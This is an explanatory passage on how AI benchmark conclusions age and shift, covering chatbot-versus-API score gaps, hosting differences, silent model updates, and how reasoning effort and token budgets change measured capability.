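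Some claims may also have been weak from the start. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions about how consistently models describe the structure of a prompt. Only one remained strongly supported, and every failure was found without new data. If an original paper overstated its effect, a rerun would find a smaller one even if the models had not changed. The best safeguard is to repeat the test on the original model first, but companies keep retiring old models. Ten of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were no longer available by August 2026. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which gave 96 prompts to 105 models, proposes rerunning its tests on every new release and keeping the transcripts so that later researchers can still make the comparison.

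The trend line can also hide differences between models. For example, an effect might have vanished in ten large models but remain at 60% of its original strength in ten small ones, with both sizes spread evenly over the release dates. The line would sit at about 0.3 and the claim would count as weakened, although no model in the panel shows an effect of that size. If the most recent models were mostly large, the line would slope downwards even though neither group had improved. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. This matters to people who choose small models because they are free or run on a laptop.

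Keeping the original questions can make new models look worse than they are. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual accuracy and warned that benchmarks become outdated as the world changes. If an answer key still lists a former prime minister, a model that names the current one loses a point.

### A new model in an old configuration

A rerun with the original setup changes the model but keeps the old configuration, which may be far from the new model's strongest one.

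A capability failure that disappears in newer models is stronger evidence about what models can do than one that persists. If new models stop making a mistake under the original setup, they didn't need better elicitation to avoid it. If they still make it, it is unknown whether tools or more reasoning would help. For example, one of the weakened claims is that models invent package names. A coding agent can look up each name in the public list of packages before using it, and so catch errors that the model would make on its own. The study's figures therefore probably understate how many capability failures people can now avoid, but finding the actual number would require testing each claim in several configurations.

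Researchers can't always keep the configuration fixed when they rerun an old test on a newer model. GPT-3.5 had no reasoning mode, so a researcher who reruns a GPT-3.5 test on a model that has one must decide whether to turn it on. If reasoning is on, some of the improvement comes from the setting, and if it is off, the test measures the new model in a configuration that many people don't use.

The setup can also miss a failure that appears only in longer use. One of the expired claims is that models abandon correct answers when challenged, but University of Arizona News (2026) reported that seven models gave way to misinformed pressure and argument in conversation, a weakness that one-off interactions might not reveal. If the original test challenged the model only once, the same model could keep its answer in that test and still give way in a longer conversation.

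### Whether to assume that newer models are better

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on language generation, argues that a newer model's improvement on a particular task has to be shown by experiment. His example is a study of people using chatbots for medical advice, which tested GPT-4o and two other models that are now old. GPT-5.4 might do better, he writes, but "we cannot just assume this is the case". He applies the same rule to prompts, since a prompt that works better than another with GPT-4o may not do so with GPT-5.4.

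Reiter doesn't think old studies keep all their value. He finds it uninteresting that one obsolete model outscored another, and such rankings can be fragile. In *HALLMARK*, two models were 0.3 percentage points apart in both test sessions, but their order reversed. Reiter thinks it more useful to know the best score that any model achieved, and most useful to know that all the models failed in the same way, since this may reveal a limit of the technology. The shelf-life study gives some support to this view, because several limits that many models shared have weakened without disappearing. But shared failures can also disappear, as the letter-counting errors did.

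The opposing worry is that people read old results as descriptions of current AI. Axios reports that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, criticised the same medical-advice study for relying on three specific models. Axios also warns that researchers who can't keep up risk spreading misinformation themselves. Turner cites a paper published in April 2026 that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but tested only GPT-4o. He has no complaint about the experiment, and its authors acknowledged the limitation, but he wouldn't draw sweeping conclusions from it. Publication delays make the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the median model was already 15.6 months old when the study testing it came out.

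News headlines can omit even the name of the model. In November 2025, Tech.co reported on new research under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time" (Mallett, 2025), which doesn't give a version. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) traces the problem to grammar. If the experiment was sound, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about the present and can become false.

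Reiter and the critics of old studies warn against different mistakes, and the shelf-life study gives a rough idea of how common each would be. Of its 50 effects, 22 had expired and 17 had weakened, so assuming that all were still at full strength would have been wrong for 39, and assuming that all had expired would have been wrong for 28. Newer models do not always improve. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported in 2025 that the newest models were especially prone to oversimplifying research, although that finding is now old enough to need retesting. The type of claim offers some guidance on whether it still holds. Mistakes with checkable answers that were first reported in GPT-3.5 have probably become much rarer in the best current models, but there is much less reason to expect models used as judges to have stopped favouring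 their own answers.

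## What changes between free chatbots, paid chatbots and the API

When someone reruns an old test on a newer model, the choice between a chatbot and an API can change the result. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven AI systems through their chatbot websites and through the closest matching APIs. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. All the chatbot accounts were paid. Free users often get a different model, so the gap between a free chatbot and the best public AI can be much larger.

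### From the prompt to the answer

A developer using an API names a model in each request, and the model receives little beyond the text the developer wrote. It has no tools, standing instructions or memory of earlier conversations unless the developer supplies them. In a chatbot, the company makes most of these choices, and the user sees only some of them.

Which model answers depends on the user's plan and menu choice, but the company may also route requests between versions, for example to test a new one on some users. The amount of reasoning can also vary under the same menu option, which can matter a great deal on hard problems. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while the user has the fast "Instant" option selected.

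Usage caps can change the model during a study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says a user who reaches a reasoning limit may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT switches automatically from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking when the weekly allowance runs out. A researcher who types 300 exam questions into one account could get the last 100 answers from a weaker model, and would have to notice the switch to exclude them.

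The chatbot then assembles the text that the model will read, starting with a *system prompt*, standing instructions from the company that the user normally doesn't see. It may add tool descriptions, saved facts about the user and earlier messages, so the model may receive quite different texts when two people type the same question.

All of this has to fit in the *context window*, the most text the model can take into account at once. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for free users of the Instant model, with room for about 12 pages of the user's own text. In April 2026, Google gave free users of its Gemini app 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 on its Plus plan and a million on its Pro and Ultra plans. Google estimates that a million tokens is up to 1,500 pages, so 32,000 tokens is up to about 48 pages. If a free user uploads a 100-page report and gets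 a poor summary, the model may not have had the whole report in its context window.

The model may search the web or run code while answering, and the company may filter or reformat the answer. Chatbots often provide search by default, but developers using the API have to request it. So the API isn't always the stronger configuration. On a question about last week's news, a free chatbot with search could well beat a stronger model that a tester uses through the API without search.

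### What the plans include

Free and paid plans usually differ most in which model they offer. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offered in their ordinary chatbots in November 2026. The terms for Fable, Anthropic's most expensive family of models to use, come partly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

| Product | Free plan | Standard paid plan | Higher personal plans |
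|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions | Plus: GPT-6 Sol at up to High reasoning effort | Pro: also Extra High effort, and GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude | Sonnet and Haiku models | Pro: also Opus models, the Claude Code agent and the Research feature, with Fable at extra cost | Max and Ultra: also Fable, for up to half of the weekly usage limit |

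Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The Think button gives it more time but does not switch to a stronger model, so no setting on the free plan gives access to GPT-6 Sol. Most of this difference between tiers therefore comes from the model. Claude's plans differ in much the same way. Anthropic lists web search, memory and context windows of up to a million tokens for both free and paid users, but limits Opus, Fable and the coding agent to paying users.

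Even the most expensive plan doesn't include every model in the chat window. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex and in Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, but not in ordinary chat. A researcher with a Pro subscription who tests only the chat window therefore misses OpenAI's newest models.

Google has changed its plans repeatedly, so a study that names only the subscription may describe different models in different months. In May 2026, Google began measuring Gemini usage by computing power instead of by number of prompts, so long conversations and difficult questions now use up an allowance faster. AI Pro subscribers get four times the free limit, and Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model among the plan's benefits. TechRadar's *Google is changing which models you can access* reported that people on the free and Plus tiers were about to lose some Gemini models.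 Velasco (2026), in *I canceled Google AI Plus after the downgrade*, describes using the Pro model whenever possible because its answers were more thorough than those of the smaller Flash models.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters within one chatbot, although they did not set out to compare tiers. On paid Claude accounts, Opus 4.6 averaged 87.3% across nine benchmarks, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 84.1% and Haiku 4.5 averaged 76.1%. The differences were much larger on AA-Omniscience, a test of expert factual knowledge, where Opus scored 49.9%, Sonnet 41.4% and Haiku 11.6%. If the current models are spaced similarly, Claude's free plan, which has no Opus, would score about 3 points lower on average with Sonnet and about 11 points lower with Haiku than a paid plan with Opus. That estimate leaves out usage caps and other differences between the plans.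 Measuring the whole difference would require sending the same questions from free and paid accounts at the same time.

### The same questions through a chatbot and an API

Wang and colleagues used that kind of design to compare paid chatbots with APIs. They tested two ChatGPT systems (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Running all 28,659 questions from six popular benchmarks on chatbot websites would have taken too long, so they used a published selection of the 858 most informative. They also added samples from AA-Omniscience, BBQ (a test of social bias) and AITA (a test of sycophancy).

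Wang's team used a program to enter each question on the chatbot's website, in a new conversation with memory and personalisation switched off. The program waited until every chatbot and API session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that an update between tests could not affect only the chatbots or only the API. The team ran the whole procedure five times between March and May 2026. They turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the chatbot and the API, with a request not to search the web. The same software graded all the answers, and its grades matched those given by hand for 98.7% of the 1,280 answers checked.

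| Benchmark | What a system has to do | API score | Chatbot score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of a scene | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
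| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two options | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Answer without relying on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall expert facts | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Judge a dispute without simply siding with the user | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

The systems scored an average of 3.4 points lower through their chatbots than through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Every system did worse through its chatbot, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API scored higher in 52 of 63 comparisons. Most of the exceptions were tiny, but GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the chatbot by 3 points on HellaSwag and 2.5 on BBQ, and both differences were statistically significant.

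The AITA benchmark contributes more than a third of the average gap. It is named after a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each test item pairs a post whose author the forum supported with a rewritten version in which the author is at fault, and a system fails if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API and 44.2% in the chatbot, a 28.4-point difference that is the largest in the study. Without AITA, the average gap falls to about 2.3 points. On the six general-ability benchmarks alone it is about 2.1, so the chatbot setting makes only a small difference to performance on exam questions.

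The largest gap on a general benchmark was 19 points, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande. It scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the chatbot, on a test where guessing would score 50%. No other system lost more than 7.4 points on WinoGrande. Two chatbot attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong only 77.5% of the time, compared with 95.9% through the API. Skipped reasoning alone would probably not explain the chatbot's score, because GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off still scored 85.4% through the API. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what caused the gap.

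The access route also changed which systems scored higher. The average rank correlation between chatbot and API results was 0.52, where 1 means the systems finished in the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku was narrowly ahead in the chatbot, by 89.0% to 88.3%. Rankings were similar across the two routes on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. They matched poorly on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96% and a difference of a point or two was enough to reorder them. The low average therefore reflects closely bunched scores more than large changes in ability.

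Wang and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that moving from the API to the chatbot can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on a typical benchmark, about the same as the chatbot penalty for GPT 5.4 Thinking. But that figure is the size of the difference regardless of which model was ahead. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would have raised scores on most of them.

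### Trying to reproduce the chatbot through the API

If a developer could copy a chatbot's settings, API tests would still be a good guide to what users see. Wang's team first tried copying the system prompts. Companies don't generally publish the exact prompts they use, so the team added publicly circulating versions, which may be incomplete or out of date, to the API requests for five of the systems.

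The system prompts had large effects on API scores but often failed to bring them closer to the chatbot's. Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from 97.0% to 92.2% on WinoGrande, almost exactly its chatbot score of 92.0%. But GPT 5.3 Instant dropped from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag, where the chatbot scored 91.3%. On AITA, the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the chatbot's 68.1%. Averaged over all 45 pairings of system and benchmark, the API with a system prompt scored only about half a point above the chatbot, mainly because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The difference remained statistically significant in 22 of the 45 pairings, and the prompts hardly changed its average size, ignoring direction.

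System prompts better explained why the chatbots were less consistent than the API. Across all seven systems, repeated API runs agreed 96.9% of the time and repeated chatbot runs 94.8%. For the five systems with published prompts, adding those prompts to the API runs lowered agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the remaining difference from the chatbots could easily be due to chance.

The team also varied the amount of reasoning and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight cases, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. But the team ran these checks on only four models and two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag, where the typical gap was 2.4 points. They did not test WinoGrande or AITA, which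 had the largest gaps, so different reasoning settings may still account for some of those gaps.

Different model versions could also explain the difference, and no outside test can rule this out. Companies don't generally reveal exactly which version of a model their chatbot uses, so the team matched each chatbot to the closest API model using public documentation and the names on screen. If OpenAI's chatbot ran a smaller or differently trained version of GPT 5.4, part of the difference would come from the model rather than from elicitation.

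The study also provides little evidence about everyday use with search and other tools switched on, which might reverse the gap on factual questions. All of its benchmarks use short, self-contained questions, and most are now easy for these models. It tested only one paid plan per company (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), so the gap could be larger or smaller on other plans.

### One model at different hosting companies

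Testers who use an API for an open-weight model also have to choose a host, because any company with suitable computers can offer one. Epoch AI tested several open models from 2025 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing only the host. Every model's score varied with the host, some more than others.

Many of the differences came from hosting faults rather than the models' knowledge of science. Some hosts rejected requests when they received too many. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before they reached the length limit. Several enforced a lower limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to work through the questions properly, and some hosts didn't allow that many. A model that runs out of tokens during a calculation gets the question wrong, even if it would have found the answer with a few more.

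Settings can also fail to reach the model correctly. Epoch AI reached many hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies. When Epoch AI requested low, medium and high reasoning effort from gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's service, the setting wasn't passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A researcher who saw only those results might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

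The request format also affects scores. Most hosts accept a standard format that OpenAI introduced, which makes it easy to test many models with one program but doesn't always support everything a model can do. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer service simulation, through the company's own interface than through the standard one. OpenAI reported a smaller gain, up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, from using its newer format.

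Epoch AI's experiment probably exaggerates the differences that careful testers would see. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer, whereas for its published scores it normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone. It also averaged only four runs per host, and the score for gpt-oss varied by chance between about 74% and 80% even on a single host. But the errors are easy to miss in a large automated test. They were also worse for a newly released model, GLM-4.6, than for the more established Qwen3, so evaluators who test a new open model soon after its release are likely to encounter the most errors.

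### Updates under the same name

A chatbot can change between two tests even if the user changes no settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 began rolling out in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and paying users who had selected "Latest" were moved to it automatically. On 16 October, GPT-6 Pro gained the ability to split a task among several agents working in parallel but kept its name, so tests of "GPT-6 Pro" from early October and November could give different results. In August, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without renaming it.

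Public documentation doesn't always show which model was running. According to OpenAI's release notes for 7 October, free users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. But its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna at the start of November, as did its main help page later that month.

An API offers some protection against model changes, because developers can often request a dated version. Wang's team used a version of GPT 5.4 dated 5 March 2026. For GPT 5.3 Instant, they used a name ending in "chat-latest", which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time. They reduced the problem by sending each question to the chatbot and the API at the same moment, but OpenAI could still have updated one before the other.

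### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In 2023, an apparent drop in GPT-4's abilities started a dispute over what such changes mean. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the model in March and again in June whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news outlets ran headlines saying ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou said it was very difficult to say whether the model was getting better or worse in general.

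All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that GPT-4 hadn't checked the numbers in either March or June, and that an update had only changed its usual answer from "yes" to "no". If it had answered "yes" to 97.6% of numbers in March and 2.4% in June, whether or not they were prime, it would have scored 50% both times on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

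Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. They concluded that it now responded differently to certain prompts, so people needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same ability. An update can lower a model's score with the old prompt without changing its best achievable score. The elicitation gap then widens, and the model seems worse to anyone who keeps using the old prompt.

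Their argument doesn't show that GPT-4 had kept all its abilities. A test made up entirely of primes can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to recognise them from one that never had it. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its measures had improved. To find out whether a model has lost an ability, a tester has to try several prompts on both the old and new versions while both are available.

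For people who depend on a model, changed behaviour can be as harmful as lost capability. Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built software on GPT models, told *Scientific American* that a change to the underlying model can make an entire application misbehave. For example, the June version of GPT-4 began adding accurate descriptions to the code it wrote, which could break a program designed to receive only code.

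The same distinction applies to Claude Haiku's 28-point gap on AITA. If the chatbot and the API ran the same model, the API score shows Haiku could avoid siding with both authors in most of the pairs, and the lower chatbot score reflects how it behaved in that product. A safety evaluator would therefore use the API score, while someone studying the advice chatbot users get would use the chatbot score.

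## How reasoning effort and token budgets change scores

A tester who uses an API also decides how much computing power, or test-time compute, a model can use on each task. When AISI researchers raised token budgets above the usual limits, average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks but by less than 1.5 points on three others. How much a low budget understates a model's capability depends on the task and on what the model can do with extra tokens.

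### Ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to try to raise a model's score is to let it reason for longer before it answers. This can help with a proof or a calculation, but it won't supply a fact the model never learned. More reasoning can also stop helping. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, peaks at a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply. The study used that limit and a high effort setting throughout, so it tested the effect of the total budget for a task, not the effect of the effort setting.

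A model in a scaffold can also work for longer, running commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. This only helps if the results contain useful information. It also uses tokens quickly, because the scaffold sends the history back to the model at every step. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on one coding benchmark take about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, most of which is presumably text the model has already read. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary, a technique called *context compaction*. A poor summary may omit a failed approach, which the model may then try again.

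Testers can also let a model submit a second answer. This helps only if the model gets some sign of whether the first was right, such as a failed test or an error message. Without that feedback, it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Finally, a tester can run several attempts in parallel, each starting from scratch. If every attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

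pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help on a task the model always fails. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k answers is correct, so it doesn't account for a user who can't test the answers and has to pick one.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

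McFadyen and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The main experiment tested six of them on five benchmarks: three successive models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to 4.6). All six used the same simple scaffold, which summarised the history when it passed 130,000 tokens.

Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, each submission returned whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. Without feedback, each submission returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers in either case, but the run stopped early if a second language model judged that the first was repeating itself.

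The table gives the average gain from the usual budget to the tested one. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column gives the gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
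|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Answer expert-level academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | Solve advanced maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Complete tasks by typing computer commands | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Answer difficult health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

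TerminalBench's small gain of 1.3 points is misleading because the token budget rose by only about a third from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens. Scores rose more per doubling of the budget than they did on HLE, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. TerminalBench normally limits time, not tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so ordinary tests probably stop most tasks much earlier and understate achievable scores by more than 1.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, counting from 1 million tokens, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points.

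Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench levelled off more clearly. On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget about 600 times larger improved scores by almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether this was because the models lacked medical knowledge, the scaffold suited the task poorly, or the automated grader failed to recognise better answers.

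The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. The gain also varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

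The gains in the table understate the benefit of resubmission because models could already submit several answers within the usual budget, whereas ordinary tests generally accept one. From the first submission to the best result, scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on HLE. McFadyen and colleagues converted HealthBench scores to pass or fail and found a rise of 14.2 points, 90% of which came in the first three submissions. A test that accepts one answer can therefore miss a sizeable gain even on a benchmark where a larger token budget makes no difference.

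They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on HLE, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On the other three benchmarks it added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was large enough for each short run to make progress. On FrontierMath, ten runs did better than one only at a total of 9 to 10 million tokens, and the three newest of the six models did worse with the split budget.

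### What each doubling of the budget adds

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. As a formula,

S(B) = a + b · log2(B),

where S(B) is the success rate at budget B, b is the gain per doubling, and a sets the height of the line. AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.64 doublings, so

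b = (30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

When B is measured in millions of tokens, a is about −0.4, and the line gives scores of about 17% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 100 million. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens adds about 12 points, while raising it from 50 million to 100 million adds about 5.

The line can't continue indefinitely in either direction. Below about 1 million tokens, it gives a negative success rate. It reaches 100% after 13 more doublings from 50 million, at about 410 billion tokens per attempt, and then gives scores above 100%. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a 410-billion-token attempt could cost nearly half a million dollars.

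A real curve usually flattens long before then. If 40% of the tasks need a technique that the model can't work out, its score can't rise above 60% however many tokens it gets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found such plateaus among models from every release period it examined. The rising part of a curve doesn't show where the plateau will begin, and AISI regards predicting high-budget scores from low-budget runs as an open problem.

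### Why longer tasks need more tokens

Scores may rise steadily with the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and compared the time each takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law,

T = k · h^α,

where T is the number of tokens, h is the human time, k is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs five times as many.

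Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours. With α at 1, each doubling of the budget lets the model complete the next group, so the score rises in equal steps, as the log-linear rule describes. Once the budget covers the eight-hour tasks, no groups remain and the score stops rising.

The fitted law gives a rough minimum for the tokens a task needs, not a typical number, because it uses the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task and leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Individual tasks also vary widely around it. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. This implies that an hour-long task needs about 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the law predicts only 60 times as many even with α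 at 1. The rule of thumb is therefore a poor guide to choosing a budget.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models with the fastest human solvers on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. For GPT-5.4, tokens per correct answer rose with human time to the power of 0.644, so a problem that took people twice as long needed about 56% more tokens. Tokens therefore grew more slowly than human time, contrary to the study's prediction. But the calculation includes only problems that the model solved at least half the time, so it doesn't show that extra tokens would help with the hardest ones.

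### How the budget changes measured progress

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget tends to lower strong models' scores more than weak models'. A budget too small for an eight-hour task makes no difference to a model that couldn't do the task anyway, but it can cause a more capable model to fail. Using the same budget for both can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

AISI limits its regular cybersecurity tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this limit is meant to keep results comparable over time. The tests measure time horizons at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

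When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the estimated frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The fitted trend for models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, although AISI's two estimates cover different periods and can't be combined exactly.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain, partly because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier been unable to calculate any horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap. Its later estimate uses a statistical penalty that prevents extreme results, so the figure may depend partly on that choice.

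Even with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The budget can't have been the only limit on the horizon, because a budget 20 times larger made the horizon only about seven times longer. The power law implies that the horizon would have become at least 20 times longer if the budget had been the only limit.

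AISI says newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, but this isn't true of every benchmark. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in compute on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. MIRI found that newer models scored higher and could use larger token budgets before their scores levelled off, but it found no consistent change in how much they gained per token.

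A steeper trend at high budgets could mean that AI is becoming more capable or that people are just spending more on it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, part of the rise in time horizons comes from higher spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that bigger tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. On this view, the relevant figure is the cost of the AI's work as a share of what a person would charge. If that share stays constant while the tasks get longer, higher spending doesn't explain the progress.

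AISI's costs of $10 or even $60 are far less than an expert would charge for several hours of work, which favours Redwood Research's reading for cybersecurity tasks. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs only illustrate the idea with invented data and don't test it.

### When more compute doesn't help

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from longer runs. The researchers built General AgentBench from seven existing benchmarks of web search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Each agent had to choose from one large set of tools, many of them irrelevant to its task. When an agent tried to finish early, the scaffold prompted it to continue until its history reached a set length.

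Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, improved on search tasks until its history reached 112,000 tokens, then did not improve significantly. Li and colleagues attribute the declines partly to chance and partly to the growing history, which seemed to interfere with reasoning that had worked in shorter runs. They tried summarising the history and having GPT-5 check the work. These methods raised some scores, but performance still levelled off or fell in the two models and two types of task they tested.

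The results conflict less with AISI's than they seem to, because the two studies score runs differently. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if the model finds the right answer at any point, even if it later abandons that answer, so their curves can never fall. Li and colleagues score the final outcome. Their method is closer to what a user gets when nobody can check the intermediate answers, although few users would force an agent to continue after it had finished.

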